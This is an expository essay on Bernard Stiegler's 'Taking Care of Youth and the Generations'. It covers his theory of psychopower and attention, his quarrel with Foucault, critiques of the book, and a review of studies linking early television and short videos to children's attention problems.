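# Bernard Stiegler on psychopower and the destruction of attention in "Taking Care of Youth and the Generations"

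## The book and its account of attention

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher who wrote about technology and its role in human memory. He published *Prendre soin 1. De la jeunesse et des générations* in January 2008, and Stephen Barker's English translation, *Taking Care of Youth and the Generations*, followed in 2010. In the book, Stiegler argues that television and marketing capture young people's attention on an industrial scale and so destroy their capacity for attention. He named this power "psychopower", as a counterpart to Michel Foucault's "biopower", and called for a public policy of care in response.

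Stiegler came to philosophy in prison, where he served from 1978 to 1983 for armed robbery. He read and wrote every day and studied by correspondence with a professor at Toulouse, as Crogan recounts in *Knowledge, Care And Trans-Individuation*, an interview from November 2007. He later studied with Jacques Derrida, directed cultural development at the Pompidou Centre in Paris and co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association for public debate on technology and culture. His father worked for the French state broadcaster and installed a television at home in 1952, the year Stiegler was born.

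The book responds to two developments in France. Since an ordinance of 1945, French juvenile justice had put education ahead of punishment, but by the time Stiegler wrote, several laws and bills treated minors as answerable for their own acts. According to Cormann's *Au-delà du principe de plaisir* (2007), Stiegler thought such laws shut children out of the care that society owes them, because legal adulthood brings a duty to look after minors, and a court that treats a child as an adult cancels that duty. The other development was an advertising campaign by a children's television channel, which Stiegler attacks at the start of the book, as Crisostomo notes in *Taking Care of Our Attention* (2012). Commentators in English give the channel different names, but it was almost certainly Canal J, which made its programmes for six- to ten-year-olds, according to Kidscreen's *Pair of French rivals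 slaying them with style* (2007). Stiegler saw the same fault in both cases, that adults were giving up their position as adults, and he asked what children deserve, whoever they are.

Stiegler found a blunt statement of the commercial side in a 2004 remark by Patrick Le Lay, head of TF1, a television channel privatised in 1987: "What we sell to Coca-Cola is available human brain time." In Stiegler's *the epoch of psychopower... between shame and contempt* (2025), an essay first published in French in 2008, the translators give the remark at greater length. Le Lay explained that programmes entertain and relax viewers to prepare them between two advertisements, and that nothing is harder to obtain than this availability.

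Le Lay was describing the attention economy from the seller's side. In this economy, human attention is the scarce good, and firms attract it with something cheap or free and then sell access to it. Online, people also leave data behind wherever they direct their attention, and Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Questions Concerning Attention and Stiegler's Therapeutics*, counts this data as a commodity too. Stiegler objects to the concept of attention behind such markets. In the book's seventh chapter, available in Spanish as Stiegler's *¿Qué es la filosofía?* (2021), he complains that the attention economy reduces attention to retention, meaning what a mind takes in and keeps, and leaves out care. For example, a channel can sell an hour of a child's concentration for the same price whether or not the child cares about anything by the end of it.

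### From a melody to a stored past

The complaint makes sense only under Stiegler's own definition of attention. In French, as in English, "attention" can mean either concentration or consideration for others. Stiegler told Crogan that this double meaning interested him a great deal. He treats attention as a single capacity, both mental and social, that children acquire through upbringing and teaching.

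Stiegler based the mental half of his account of attention on the work of Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, which studies experience as it appears to the person who has it. Husserl used the example of a tune. A listener who hears the second note still holds on to the first; otherwise they would hear separate sounds and no tune. Primary retention is this hold, within the present moment, on what has just passed. Secondary retention is ordinary memory, such as remembering a tune heard last year. Stiegler argues that secondary retention shapes primary retention, because nobody retains everything in a passing moment, and what a person selects depends on what they have already lived through. From this selection the mind forms protentions, which are expectations of what comes next. Stiegler describes attention as retentions and protentions working together.

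A recording makes the link between primary and secondary retention plausible. The sound is identical each time it is played, but the second hearing differs from the first because the listener now remembers the first and notices other things. The recording is also an example of tertiary retention, Stiegler's addition to Husserl's terms, which is memory stored outside the mind, in writing, film or a database.

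The social half of attention comes from tertiary retention. Stiegler's lecture *Biopower, psychopower and the logic of the scapegoat* describes how members of a group give their common memories a material form, in a text or an image. Someone who lived through none of what is remembered can then take these memories in by projecting their own memories onto them. Stiegler calls this process adoption, and education is adoption carried on deliberately from one generation to the next.

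A father reads *Little Red Riding Hood* to his five-year-old daughter. When he reaches the big teeth, she still holds the start of the sentence in mind as she hears its end, which is primary retention. She once met a large dog, and that memory, a secondary retention, makes the teeth stand out for her, where another child might focus on the basket of food. Her expectation of a bite is protention. The book is a tertiary retention, a warning about strangers that other people wrote down centuries before she was born. She has never seen a wolf, so she imagines it with the dog's growl, and in doing so she takes on a caution that began with other people.

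All four terms also apply when the same tale is shown on television, and the programme is a tertiary retention just as the book is. But when her father reads her the book, he can stop at the grandmother's door and ask who is behind it, so that she has to put her expectation into words, and he cares what she answers. The broadcast runs at a fixed pace for every child watching, and an advertisement may follow the wolf, from a company that has paid to reach her. After years of this, children who watch the same programmes share more and more of their secondary retentions, and so they come to notice and expect the same things. Stiegler calls this an "industrially synchronised collective hallucination".

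Much of this comparison depends on the circumstances. A tired father can read aloud without paying attention, and a father on the sofa can ask the same question about the wolf on television. Stiegler explains how broadcasts could weaken a child's attention, but the four terms are not enough to determine how often they do or by how much.

### Family and school against the media

Stiegler distinguishes two means of shaping attention. A psychotechnique is a practice that forms attention, such as reading, writing or meditation. A psychotechnology is an industrial system that captures attention, and his main example is broadcast television. In the seventh chapter he calls psychotechnologies the heirs of psychotechniques. He did not always keep the terms distinct, and in the interview with Crogan he listed writing and the rituals of traditional societies among the psychotechnologies. The distinction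 must therefore be between people who practise something themselves, under a teacher who wants them to improve, and people whose attention a company holds in order to sell it. It cannot depend on the apparatus, since a camera in a school film club serves a psychotechnique.

Each of the two kinds of means is used by a different kind of organisation. Stiegler calls the family and the school programming institutions because they determine much of what a child will remember and expect. He calls media and marketing companies programming industries, and argues that they compete with the institutions for this role and are trying to replace them. The institutions' declared goal was *majorité*, adulthood understood as the ability to think without a guardian. Stiegler traces this goal to Kant, Condorcet and Jules Ferry, the minister behind France's free secular schools.

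Stiegler describes the takeover in Freud's terms. Small children model themselves on their parents, which Freud called primary identification, and so absorb a sense of what is allowed. A child who depends on television too early finds its models there instead. Because those models are artificial, Stiegler argues, the child makes up for what is missing with merchandise and grows into a heavy consumer. He gave this account in a November 2009 interview with the French monthly *Philosophie magazine*, which survives in a file from the group Club Discussion, *Devenir ce que l'on est malgré ou grâce aux modèles ?* (2020). The account is a psychoanalytic hypothesis, and a reader who doubts Freud on identification has little reason to accept it as it stands.

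The reversal of the generations follows from this contest. Advertisers speak to children, children tell their parents what to buy, and the parents comply. In the same interview Stiegler said that children now prescribe 60 per cent of purchasing behaviour. He gave no source, and the figure needs one because "prescribe" could cover anything from asking for a cereal to choosing the family car. He refused to blame the parents, though. He compared expecting them to police the television to telling victims of pollution to buy gas masks.

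Instead, on Cormann's reading of the book, children deserve adults who take the time to play and laugh with them. An adult who plays with a child wastes time in order to give it to the child, and also draws and trains the child's attention. Stiegler speaks here of an "authority of tenderness". He thought the imagination used in such games was the source of art, religion and science.

### Remedy and poison

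Play and good teachers also capture a child's attention. Stiegler accepts this, writing that attention always forms through devices that capture it. He therefore calls every technology of memory a *pharmakon*, Greek for a drug that can cure or poison. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a god offers writing to an Egyptian king as a remedy for forgetting, and the king answers that people who rely on it will forget more. A child can adopt a past they did not live only because it is recorded in objects outside the mind, but whoever controls those objects can choose which past the child gets, how fast, and for what purpose.

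Stiegler's historical example is Athens. Schoolmasters taught young Athenians to read and write, without which, Stiegler argues, there would have been no geometry. The sophists, professional teachers of persuasion, turned the same literacy into a technique for managing opinion, and Plato charged them with corrupting the young. Aristotle then studied the sophists' rhetoric to make it serve thought, and Stiegler told Crogan that education should now do the same with the new media. In his lecture, he counts schools among the devices that control behaviour by capturing attention, but distinguishes them from marketing because they capture it for the sake of knowledge.

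In a review also titled *Taking Care of Youth and the Generations*, the philosopher Peter Gratton finds it strange that Stiegler, who writes about the *pharmakon* as both poison and cure, should assume that newer technologies can only poison the young. Critics made the same complaint about newspapers, cheap paperbacks and radio. Gratton also accuses Stiegler of treating the media as one mass under central control and their audiences as all alike, and of never asking the young what they think. He argues that the schools of Ferry, which Stiegler admires, were in Stiegler's own terms a programming industry too, since Ferry also preached a French duty to civilise "inferior races".

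Stiegler's own statements contradict the charge that he saw only poison in technology. He wrote in 2008 that he did not reject industrial society and that rejecting it would be futile and irresponsible. This was not a concession to critics of the book, since two months before it came out he had told Crogan that the Internet can reduce attention and can equally increase it. In the 2009 interview he said that television was not bad in itself. The publisher quotes one notice of the book that praises him for refusing to demonise technology.

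But Gratton was reviewing this book, and the sentences he quotes from it are hard to reconcile with that position. In them, Stiegler writes that children have "become nothing more than a brain" and that the cultural industries aim to eliminate the psychic apparatus. Even if he holds that every drug is also a remedy, the book describes the media of its day almost entirely in terms of harm. Gratton also asked why interactive media should be worse than television. Stiegler gave his fullest answer late in his life, in an interview that Heidenreich and Weber-Stein published as *Bernard Stiegler* (2024). There he distinguishes adoption, meaning skilled use, from adaptation, in which the user simply gives way. A patient who takes morphine briefly and at the right dose has adopted it, while an addict has adapted to it. Adoption takes time, and new devices and applications now arrive too fast for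 anyone to learn them properly. That is a reason for alarm about the pace of change, but it leaves open whether any particular device does harm. Stiegler himself said that no *pharmakon* is bad in itself and that one has to judge case by case.

The objection about uniform audiences is harder to answer, because Stiegler's own theory supports it. If secondary retentions determine what a person notices, two children watching the same programme will notice different things and should be affected differently. He can reply that years of shared viewing reduce these differences. That may be so, but showing it would require evidence that children's memories have become more alike. His late remarks tend toward Gratton's view. He told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that skill with digital devices is loosely correlated with social class, and that young adults who grew up with social networks seemed less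 absorbed by the technology than their parents.

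## Psychopower and Foucault's biopower

Stiegler thought that Michel Foucault (1926–1984) had overlooked psychopower. Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, complained that lawyers and psychoanalysts pictured power as someone saying "you must not". He thought this left out most of what power does, since armies, workshops and schools mainly make people more skilful and useful. He argued this in a 1976 lecture at the Federal University of Bahia in Brazil, according to Viewpoint Magazine's *Towards a Socialist Art of Government*. Stiegler works through the lecture in the eighth chapter of his book, available in Spanish as *Biopoder, psicopoder y gramatización* (2021).

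### Bodies and populations

In the lecture, published in English as *The Mesh of Power* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2012), Foucault starts from two weaknesses of royal government in Europe. Much escaped the king's control; smuggling, for instance, was almost as large as legal trade. Royal power was also expensive because it worked by taking taxes and shares of the harvest, which held back the economy it depended on. Capitalism needed a power that reached everyone and helped production. Foucault argues that two inventions met this need.

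He called the earlier one discipline. It acts on individuals, down to their bodies and movements, and it developed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. His main example is the army. Once soldiers had guns that were fairly fast and accurate, each man had to keep his place in a line, move with the others and shoot well. This took long training, and a trained soldier was too valuable to waste. Schools adopted similar methods. A tutor could watch one pupil, but a secondary school had hundreds, so it sat them in rows where the teacher could see each of them, appointed monitors, and ranked pupils by marks and examinations. In some schools, pupils still stood in a crowd around the master at the start of the nineteenth century.

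Biopower appeared in the second half of the eighteenth century and acts on populations, which have properties no individual has, such as a birth rate, a death rate and a general state of health. Governments began to collect statistics on these and to act on them through housing, public hygiene and the control of migration. A ministry that drains a marsh so that fewer recruits die of fever exercises biopower, whereas a sergeant drilling one of those recruits exercises discipline. Foucault said that a government of this kind uses the population as "a machine for producing" wealth, goods and more people.

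### From producers to consumers

Stiegler accepted this as an account of how nineteenth-century capitalism became possible, but he thought the problem in the twentieth century was that factories could make more than people would buy. He told Crogan that industry can transform matter without limit, but the market can absorb only so much of the result. The main task was therefore to turn society into a machine for consumption, which required a hold on what people notice and want. Stiegler dates this change to the United States of the 1920s and 1930s. He says it entered Europe after the Second World War and overran it from the 1970s, when the oil crisis hit and the welfare state began to falter.

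| | Biopower | Psychopower |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The state | Mainly companies, often operating across borders |
| Target | The population as living beings | The attention and desire of consumers |
| Means | Statistics, public hygiene, housing, administration | Marketing, television and other psychotechnologies |
| Aim | A population that produces | A population that buys what industry produces |

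The table simplifies the history. In Bahia, Foucault called society "an archipelago of different powers" and said that the state had grown out of local ones, such as the workshop and the army, so he did not see the state as the only holder of power. Governments and politicians also use psychopower, and Stiegler's examples include American soft power and the French election campaign of 2007. In the eighth chapter he applies the word to the sophists' hold over young Athenians, so he did not think psychopower was new in kind in the twentieth century, only in its industrial scale and its owners. His brief definition of the two terms in *Pharmacology of Desire* (2011) says that biopower controls producers through the technologies of discipline, which merges discipline in institutions such as the army with the state's administration of the population.

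Stiegler named the overall change with a term from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote in 1990 that disciplinary societies were giving way to "societies of control". Discipline works inside institutions such as barracks and classrooms, while control operates everywhere and keeps adjusting to people, which Deleuze called modulation. Stiegler thought marketing was the main instrument of control. In a 1982 lecture in Vermont, Foucault had quoted Johann von Justi, an eighteenth-century German writer on administration, who held that the police govern by intervening in people's conduct in a specific, permanent and positive way. Stiegler replied that by 1982 this described the market far better than the state, and that Foucault had not noticed.

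Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who also read Deleuze, instead attribute the shift to the growth of immaterial labour, meaning work that produces knowledge or services rather than goods. Lemmens (2009) notes in *Van de biomacht van de staat naar de psychomacht van de markt*, a study of Stiegler's reading of Foucault, that Stiegler also saw this change in work but thought consumption mattered much more.

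### What the advertisers said

Stiegler's historical evidence comes from a few Americans who worked in public relations and market research. Edward Bernays (1891–1995), a nephew of Freud, drew on his uncle's ideas to found what he called public relations. His book *Propaganda* appeared in French in October 2007, three months before Stiegler's own. After the war, Ernest Dichter and Louis Cheskin brought psychoanalysis into market surveys, calling it motivation research. They told manufacturers to distinguish three levels in a customer's mind: consciousness, which nobody could manipulate, the subconscious, and the unconscious. They studied people's attitudes to products at the two lower levels. Stiegler credits Dichter with the principle that a seller should precondition customers by engraving a product's features in their brains.

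Most of this reached Stiegler through the American journalist Vance Packard, whose *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) exposed motivation research to the public. Packard wrote that from about 1950, with overproduction threatening on many fronts, executives thought less about making things and more about selling them. He quoted a text addressed to American producers in the trade paper *Advertising Age* of 24 October 1955. According to the text, the country was already so rich that consumers had no need to buy perhaps 40 per cent of its output, and they would need still less in future. If they chose not to buy it, a severe depression would soon follow.

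This is good evidence of what advertisers wanted, because they were talking to one another and to their clients, and they spoke openly of creating needs that buyers did not know they had. But they also had a financial reason to exaggerate what advertising could do. Stiegler calls McGraw-Hill, the source of the 1955 text, an advertising agency, but it was a publisher whose business magazines carried advertising, so it gained if manufacturers believed that only more advertising could save them. Dichter charged clients for access to their customers' unconscious, and modest claims would have won him fewer contracts.

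The figure of 40 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. People can want what they do not need, and a family that buys a piano has not necessarily been tricked. The depression never came, but Packard's quotations cannot show whether advertising kept people spending or rising wages and growing families did. Showing this would require comparing similar towns with and without a campaign, and Stiegler cites no such comparison. A campaign that works may also only move buyers from one brand of soap to another. Even Gratton grants that marketers shape desire, because those who fail to do so "don't last long". That is a fair inference about single products, but it gives little support to Stiegler's claim that motivation research began the destruction of young people's minds.

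### The quarrel with Foucault

Stiegler's criticism of Foucault begins with the school. Foucault described the rows, the monitors and the examinations, but pupils also learn in the classroom to read critically and so to judge those who govern them. In his lecture on biopower, Stiegler says that Foucault relied on texts from religious and military establishments and never cited the campaigners for secular education. Compulsory schooling constrains children, but it also gives them a right to knowledge. Foucault himself studied at the École normale and went on to teach at the Collège de France. A pupil who takes dictation in a silent row is under surveillance, but is also learning to write and may later use that skill to criticize surveillance.

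Foucault could answer that he insisted in Bahia that discipline increases people's abilities as well as holding them down. But the abilities he mentioned there make people more useful to an institution, and Stiegler is right that they do not include the ability to criticise it.

In his last years, Foucault wrote about discipline in a very different sense, as the "techniques of the self" of the Greeks and Romans. These were exercises, such as keeping a notebook or writing letters to a friend, through which people trained themselves to live well. The Greeks called this kind of care *epimeleia*. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), by contrast, writing mostly means the records that an institution keeps on the people it controls. Stiegler complained that Foucault never connected the two kinds of discipline, domination and care of the self. He thought Foucault had run out of time, and had also failed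 to see that writing is a *pharmakon*, which can serve either purpose.

The complaint is a little too strong. Stiegler himself quotes Foucault's definition of "governmentality" as the meeting of techniques of domination and techniques of the self. Foucault had therefore named the connection but died before he could work it out.

The most important charge for psychopower is that Foucault overlooked marketing. Gratton objects in a footnote that Stiegler has Foucault treating power wholly as a matter of the state and ignoring economics, although Foucault's 1978–79 lectures, *The Birth of Biopolitics*, were in print before Stiegler's book came out. This reply succeeds against the charge about economics, because those lectures deal largely with liberal economic thought. Foucault had introduced the previous year's course as a study of biopower, and *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower* (Erlenbusch-Anderson,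 2020) points out that readers of that course have also concentrated on themes such as government and liberalism. In his eighth chapter, Stiegler relies on lectures from 1976 and 1982 and passes over the ones in between.

Gratton's reply does not settle the narrower charge, because a philosopher can lecture on how economists understand markets without asking how an advertiser holds a child's attention. Lemmens sides with Stiegler and finds no trace of psychopower in Foucault. But his bibliography omits the lecture courses, and there are traces even in the discussion after the Bahia lecture. Foucault said there that newspapers, radio and television give so much space to crime because a frightened public accepts police control. He also said that power produces pleasure, which is why people can enjoy obeying it. Together these remarks come close to a theory of advertising, but he applied neither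 to selling.

The charge therefore holds only in a weaker form. Foucault had much of what he needed to analyse marketing but did not analyse it. As Lemmens notes, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had already described the mass media's power over minds in 1947, in their theory of the culture industry, and Stiegler refers to them constantly.

Lemmens concludes that the theory of biopower helps little against psychopower and may even distract from it. But he thinks Foucault's late work on the self is still useful, because people could also use digital media to form themselves, as the Stoics used their notebooks. On this reading, Stiegler owed Foucault more than his criticisms suggest.

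### An economy that uses up desire

Stiegler's boldest claim is that psychopower destroys what it depends on. His argument relies on a distinction between drives and desire that he takes from Freud. A drive seeks immediate satisfaction, which many objects can provide. Desire lasts and attaches to a particular object, and it can turn towards things that cannot be used up, such as a science or a friendship. In Stiegler's view, people develop desire slowly from their drives, as they grow up among adults they can identify with.

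Marketing needs to attach this energy to products. But a consumer economy also needs customers to drop each product when the next one arrives, so the attachment must not last. In *Pharmacology of Desire*, Stiegler calls this "an economy of disposability, that is, of infidelity". Someone who keeps one guitar for thirty years and learns to play it well has little reason to buy another. After years of buying and discarding, he argues, people lose the capacity for attachment and fall back on their drives. Attention declines with desire, because people only attend to what they desire. His mild example is channel surfing, where the viewer is still in front of the screen but no programme holds their attention.

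Stiegler modelled this decline on Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall. Companies innovate to protect their profits and so produce surpluses. To sell these, they exploit desire, but then desire begins to fall as well. In his essay on psychopower, Stiegler calls this a limit of capitalism and asks what a "renewable libidinal energy" would be.

Marx described workers who lose their craft to a machine and have only their labour power left. Stiegler told Crogan that the service economy likewise takes skills from consumers, who no longer know how to cook, find their way or bring up their children, and have only their purchasing power left.

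Part of this argument works without Freud. Each broadcaster gains by taking all the attention it can, but all of them suffer if viewers become harder to hold, much as fishing fleets can ruin a fishery without wanting to. But fish stocks can recover, and attention may too. A viewer who is worn out on Monday night may be fresh again on Tuesday, and broadcasters had already been selling viewers' evening attention for decades when Stiegler wrote. He needed to explain why attention would be permanently depleted, and his theory of desire was meant to do that.

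Moore points out in *Crediting Stiegler* (2024) that that theory is among Stiegler's most heavily criticised. If desire is simply part of human life, marketing may misdirect it but cannot exhaust it.

Moore, who worked with Stiegler, is more troubled by his certainty. Stiegler attacked modern capitalism for its pursuit of certainty, yet he wrote about its collapse as if his own diagnosis were beyond doubt. Moore finds the early books patiently argued but the later, more political ones short of close reading and empirical evidence. He is thinking mainly of Stiegler's last decade, but the fault is already visible in 2008. In the essay on psychopower, Stiegler counts storytelling in management, celebrity politics, Google's move into mobile phones and Microsoft's bid for Yahoo as examples of it, without saying what would not count. Moore does not conclude that Stiegler was wrong, and a prophetic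 tone does not make a claim false, but it weakens this case because Bernays and Dichter show only that companies set out to control what people want, and Stiegler writes as though they had succeeded.

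## Studies of television, screens and children's attention

For research on the young, Stiegler relied on a survey of the hours they spend with media, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, and studies of young children's television viewing by Frederick Zimmerman and Dimitri Christakis of the University of Washington.

In his essay on psychopower, Stiegler wrote that technology captures attention in the United States for more than six hours a day on average. He added that the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health-policy charity, put the figure for young people at eight and a half hours. The larger number includes simultaneous use, so an hour at the computer with the television on counts as two. The essay's translators could not trace his exact source, but they report that American teenagers' daily screen use rose from 7 hours 22 minutes in 2019 to 8 hours 39 minutes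 in 2021.

These surveys count hours but do not measure attention. Someone can spend two of those hours absorbed in a film and leave the television on in an empty kitchen for another two. Gratton complains that Stiegler repeats the hourly figures several times and simply presumes that these hours shorten attention spans.

Hayles's essay "Hyper and Deep Attention" (2007) is about the quality of attention. Deep attention is long concentration on one object, such as a novel. Hyper attention is rapid switching among several tasks or streams of information, with a taste for strong stimulation and little tolerance for boredom. Hayles thought that the young were moving towards hyper attention. Zychliński's *Wychowanie do niedojrzałości* (2011) shows that Stiegler quotes her definition in *Taking Care* and gives the figures for media hours right after it, so he may well have taken them from her.

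Gratton objects that Stiegler left out Hayles's ambivalence. Hayles saw uses for both deep and hyper attention, and a nurse on a busy ward needs hyper attention for much of a shift. In her essay, Hayles interprets a cultural change but does not test whether screens caused it.

Stiegler claims that media cause lasting damage to children's attention. How far a study can support this claim depends on its design.

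| Design | Cause? | Lasting harm? | Harm to children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of media hours | No | No | No, because it does not measure attention |
| Survey of screen use and attention at one moment | No, because inattentive people may choose more screens | No | Only if it samples children |
| Cohort study, following the same children for years | Only if researchers allow for all other relevant differences | Only up to the last follow-up | Yes, if the link is causal |
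| Experiment on young animals | Yes, in those animals | Yes, in those animals | No |
| Randomised trial | Yes | Only up to the last follow-up | Only if it enrols children |

### The 2004 cohort study

According to Zychliński, the book cites a hypothesis that Zimmerman and Christakis proposed in 2004, and mentions a higher risk of attention disorders in children who watched a lot of television between the ages of one and three. Both details suggest that the source is *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children*, by Christakis, Zimmerman and colleagues (2004).

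The team used data on 1,278 children at age one and 1,345 at age three from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey that followed families over many years. Parents reported how much television the children watched and rated their behaviour at age seven on a hyperactivity scale. The team classed a child as having attentional problems if the score was at least 1.2 standard deviations above average, and 10 per cent of the children did. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the researchers did not know whether any of the children had a medical diagnosis. The team allowed for other influences, including the home environment.

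Each extra hour of television a day at age one or age three was associated with 1.09 times the odds of attentional problems at age seven.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A child with a 10 per cent risk of attentional problems has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. If the child watches three hours more each day, the odds are multiplied by 1.09 three times, giving 0.144, or a risk of 12.6 per cent. Among a thousand such children, 126 would have attentional problems instead of 100. The study's confidence interval for age one gives a range of about 108 to 145.

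Most heavy viewers would therefore have no such problems, even if television caused the whole difference. But a small effect could still add up across many children, because about one in ten of the three-year-olds watched for seven hours a day or more.

Christakis did not know which programmes the children had watched. He suspected that the unrealistically fast pace of the images was to blame, rather than the content. Three years later he and Zimmerman compared types of programme. The University of Washington's *Watching violence on TV linked to later trouble for young boys* (2007) reports that early viewing of violent programmes doubled the risk of later attention problems. Content therefore seemed to matter, although violent programmes may also be fast. In 2004 Jennifer Kotler, a researcher at the company behind *Sesame Street*, had asked whether the first study's results applied to educational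 programmes and whether watching with a parent helped. The same questions follow from Stiegler's view of television as a *pharmakon*.

### From a hypothesis to a finding about synapses

Children rapidly form synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in their first years. In Zychliński's account, the book cites a cautious hypothesis that television during a critical phase of synaptic development *may* have profound consequences for the brain. Eight years later, however, in *Making a Mouk*, a seminar on digital education, Stiegler (2016) said that Zimmerman and Christakis "show" that early exposure to media profoundly changes how children's synapses form.

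The 2004 study did not show this. The researchers relied on parents' answers to questions and never examined a child's brain. Christakis took the idea from experiments on newborn rats, whose brains develop differently depending on how much they have to look at. He told reporters that children with attention problems could learn to compensate, and that the changes would probably be permanent if the theory held true. Stiegler left out that condition. Gratton had complained of this habit in his review of the book, saying that Stiegler had turned the tentative conjectures of two studies into a definitive claim.

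Zychliński defends the hypothesis with the case of a boy who had a bandage over one eye for several weeks as a baby and never saw with it again, although the eye itself was healthy. The case shows that early experience can shape the brain permanently. But it involved too little stimulation, while the theory about television is that the brain receives too much.

Christakis was still speaking of synapses in a 2011 talk. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, he said that the quality of these connections makes the difference between a child who develops attention problems and one who does not. In *Overstimulation of newborn mice leads to behavioral differences*, Christakis, Ramirez and Ramirez (2012) reported exposing ten-day-old mice to 70-decibel sound and visual stimulation. These mice later behaved differently from others and did worse on cognitive tests. The Society for Neuroscience's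 *Inside Neuroscience* describes overstimulated mice that could not tell new objects from familiar ones and formed fewer new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on.

Such experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide which mice to overstimulate. But noise and light in a cage are a poor model of a television programme, which a child may follow as a story and discuss with a parent.

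Stiegler's use of this research is also awkward for his position. In the essay on psychopower, he attacks the "dreadful neurobiologisation" of attention problems and argues that their causes are mainly technical, economic and political. He could reply that media act on the brain and that companies control the media. But that reply requires the claim about the brain to be true, and he had no measurements of children to support it.

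### Attention deficits and delinquency

Stiegler wrote that the United States suffers "massively" from attention deficit disorder. Gratton calls this demonstrably wrong and cites official statistics in which 4.1 per cent of adults have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with similar figures for children.

His figure for children now looks too low. Education Week's *Study* (2004) gave a range of 4 to 12 per cent of American schoolchildren. In a 2022 survey of parents, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 11.4 per cent of children aged 3 to 17 had at some point been diagnosed with ADHD. That is a large share, and on this point Stiegler was closer to the truth than his critic allowed.

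But the number of diagnoses is weak evidence of their cause. Gratton suggests that adults have become more alert to attention problems, that there is a market for ADHD drugs, and that schools want children to sit still. Any of these could raise the number of diagnoses without any change in how well children concentrate. He also points out that the label covers varied conditions, and that not all of them fit Stiegler's theory, which would explain them as failures to retain what has just passed.

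Stiegler also links inattention to rising juvenile delinquency, citing an increase between 2005 and 2006. Gratton replies that delinquency in Western Europe and the United States had fallen steeply over about twenty years, while literacy had risen. A rise over one year cannot support a claim about a generation, though the longer fall does not prove that screens are harmless, because crime has many causes.

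### The same children, analysed again

In 2010, Michael Foster and Stephanie Watkins reanalyzed the survey data used by Christakis and his colleagues, who had assumed that every extra hour of television raised the odds of attention problems by the same factor. Without this assumption, Foster and Watkins found a link only at very high levels of viewing, and it disappeared when they added two more controls. *A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* lists their reanalysis among several studies that did not find later attention problems in children who watched moderate amounts.

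McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021), in *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, took this further with a "multiverse analysis". They ran 848 versions of the analysis on data from 2,108 children, varying what counted as heavy viewing, what score counted as a problem and which controls to include. Only 166 versions, or 19.6 per cent, gave a statistically significant link, and most of these rested on choices they considered questionable.

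An earlier conference version of *Challenging the Link*, from 2019, varied the cutoff score that separated children with attention problems from the rest. Across 42 regressions with cutoffs between 110 and 130, the link with television appeared only at 123 and 124, close to the 120 that the paper attributes to the original study. If television harmed attention, the result should not depend so heavily on the cutoff.

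They also found that toddlers with a difficult temperament watched more television. A father with a restless baby may turn on the television so he can cook dinner, and the child may still be restless at seven. The extra viewing would then be a sign of the restlessness rather than its cause.

All 848 analyses use the same children, so a single quirk in the data can affect many of them at once. This could explain why the figure is 19.6 per cent, well above the 5 per cent or so expected from chance alone. The researchers suspect that it does, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In 2019 they concluded that early television has no real effect on later attention. Two years later they wrote only that these data offer no compelling evidence of harm, which is the most that a reanalysis of one survey can show.

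### Later cohorts and the question of care

The question remains open. Some researchers have followed other cohorts into their teens and found that attention problems at that age were still linked to earlier viewing after allowing for attention problems in early childhood.

Murray, Casey and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms*, studied about 13,700 children from a British cohort born at the start of the century. They compared the children's viewing at age three with their ADHD symptoms at age five, which parents rated from 0 to 10. To make groups with different viewing hours comparable, they gave more weight to children who watched an unusual amount for their background, such as heavy viewers from families whose children would normally watch little. The weighting accounted for poverty, temperament, early parenting and parents' mental health,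 among other things, but parental education remained uneven across the groups.

Children who watched for more than three hours a day scored 0.35 points higher than those who watched for one to three hours. A gap of that size would arise if about one parent in three changed one answer from "not true" to "somewhat true". Without the adjustments the gap was 0.60 points, so differences between families accounted for about two fifths of it.

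Children who watched no television did worse still, scoring 1.08 points higher than the middle group. There were only 147 of them, and the researchers suspected that they differed from other children in some hidden way. To check, they looked at how considerate the children were and how willing to share and help, which viewing time should not affect. Children who watched no television did worse on this measure too, which supports the suspicion. Heavy viewers did not differ from the middle group on it, so the check did not cast doubt on the small result for heavy viewing.

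Stiegler would not have accepted consideration for others as a neutral check, because his concept of attention includes care. The British study therefore tests both parts of this concept, though it was not designed to. Heavy viewers concentrated slightly less well, but their parents did not find them less caring. A Japanese cohort gives him more support. *Early Television Exposure and Children’s Behavioral and Social Outcomes* found that longer viewing at 18 months was associated with problems in both attention and social behaviour at 30 months, but viewing at 30 months was not.

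Neither cohort study can prove causation. Murray and colleagues had no measure of ADHD symptoms from before the viewing began, and the same parents reported both the viewing and the behaviour. They do cite a genetic study that suggests television raises the risk of ADHD. It used genes linked to viewing time as a stand-in for viewing. This avoids some of the problems with parents' reports, but the same genes may affect attention in ways unrelated to viewing.

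### Short videos and phones

Research on short videos, such as those on TikTok, is newer and often weaker in design. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* surveyed medical students at a single point in time. Those who watched more often had poorer control of their attention, but total viewing time made no significant difference. Opening an app forty times a day for one minute may therefore matter more than watching for forty minutes in one sitting. If so, the media hours that Stiegler cited are the wrong measure. But easily distracted students may also reach for their phones more often, and the participants were not children.

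Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, set out to review the evidence on short videos and cognition in people aged 25 or under, which nobody had previously reviewed separately from the evidence on other media. Their search returned 1,498 records. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, but it concerns mental health, and a person can be anxious or unhappy and still concentrate well.

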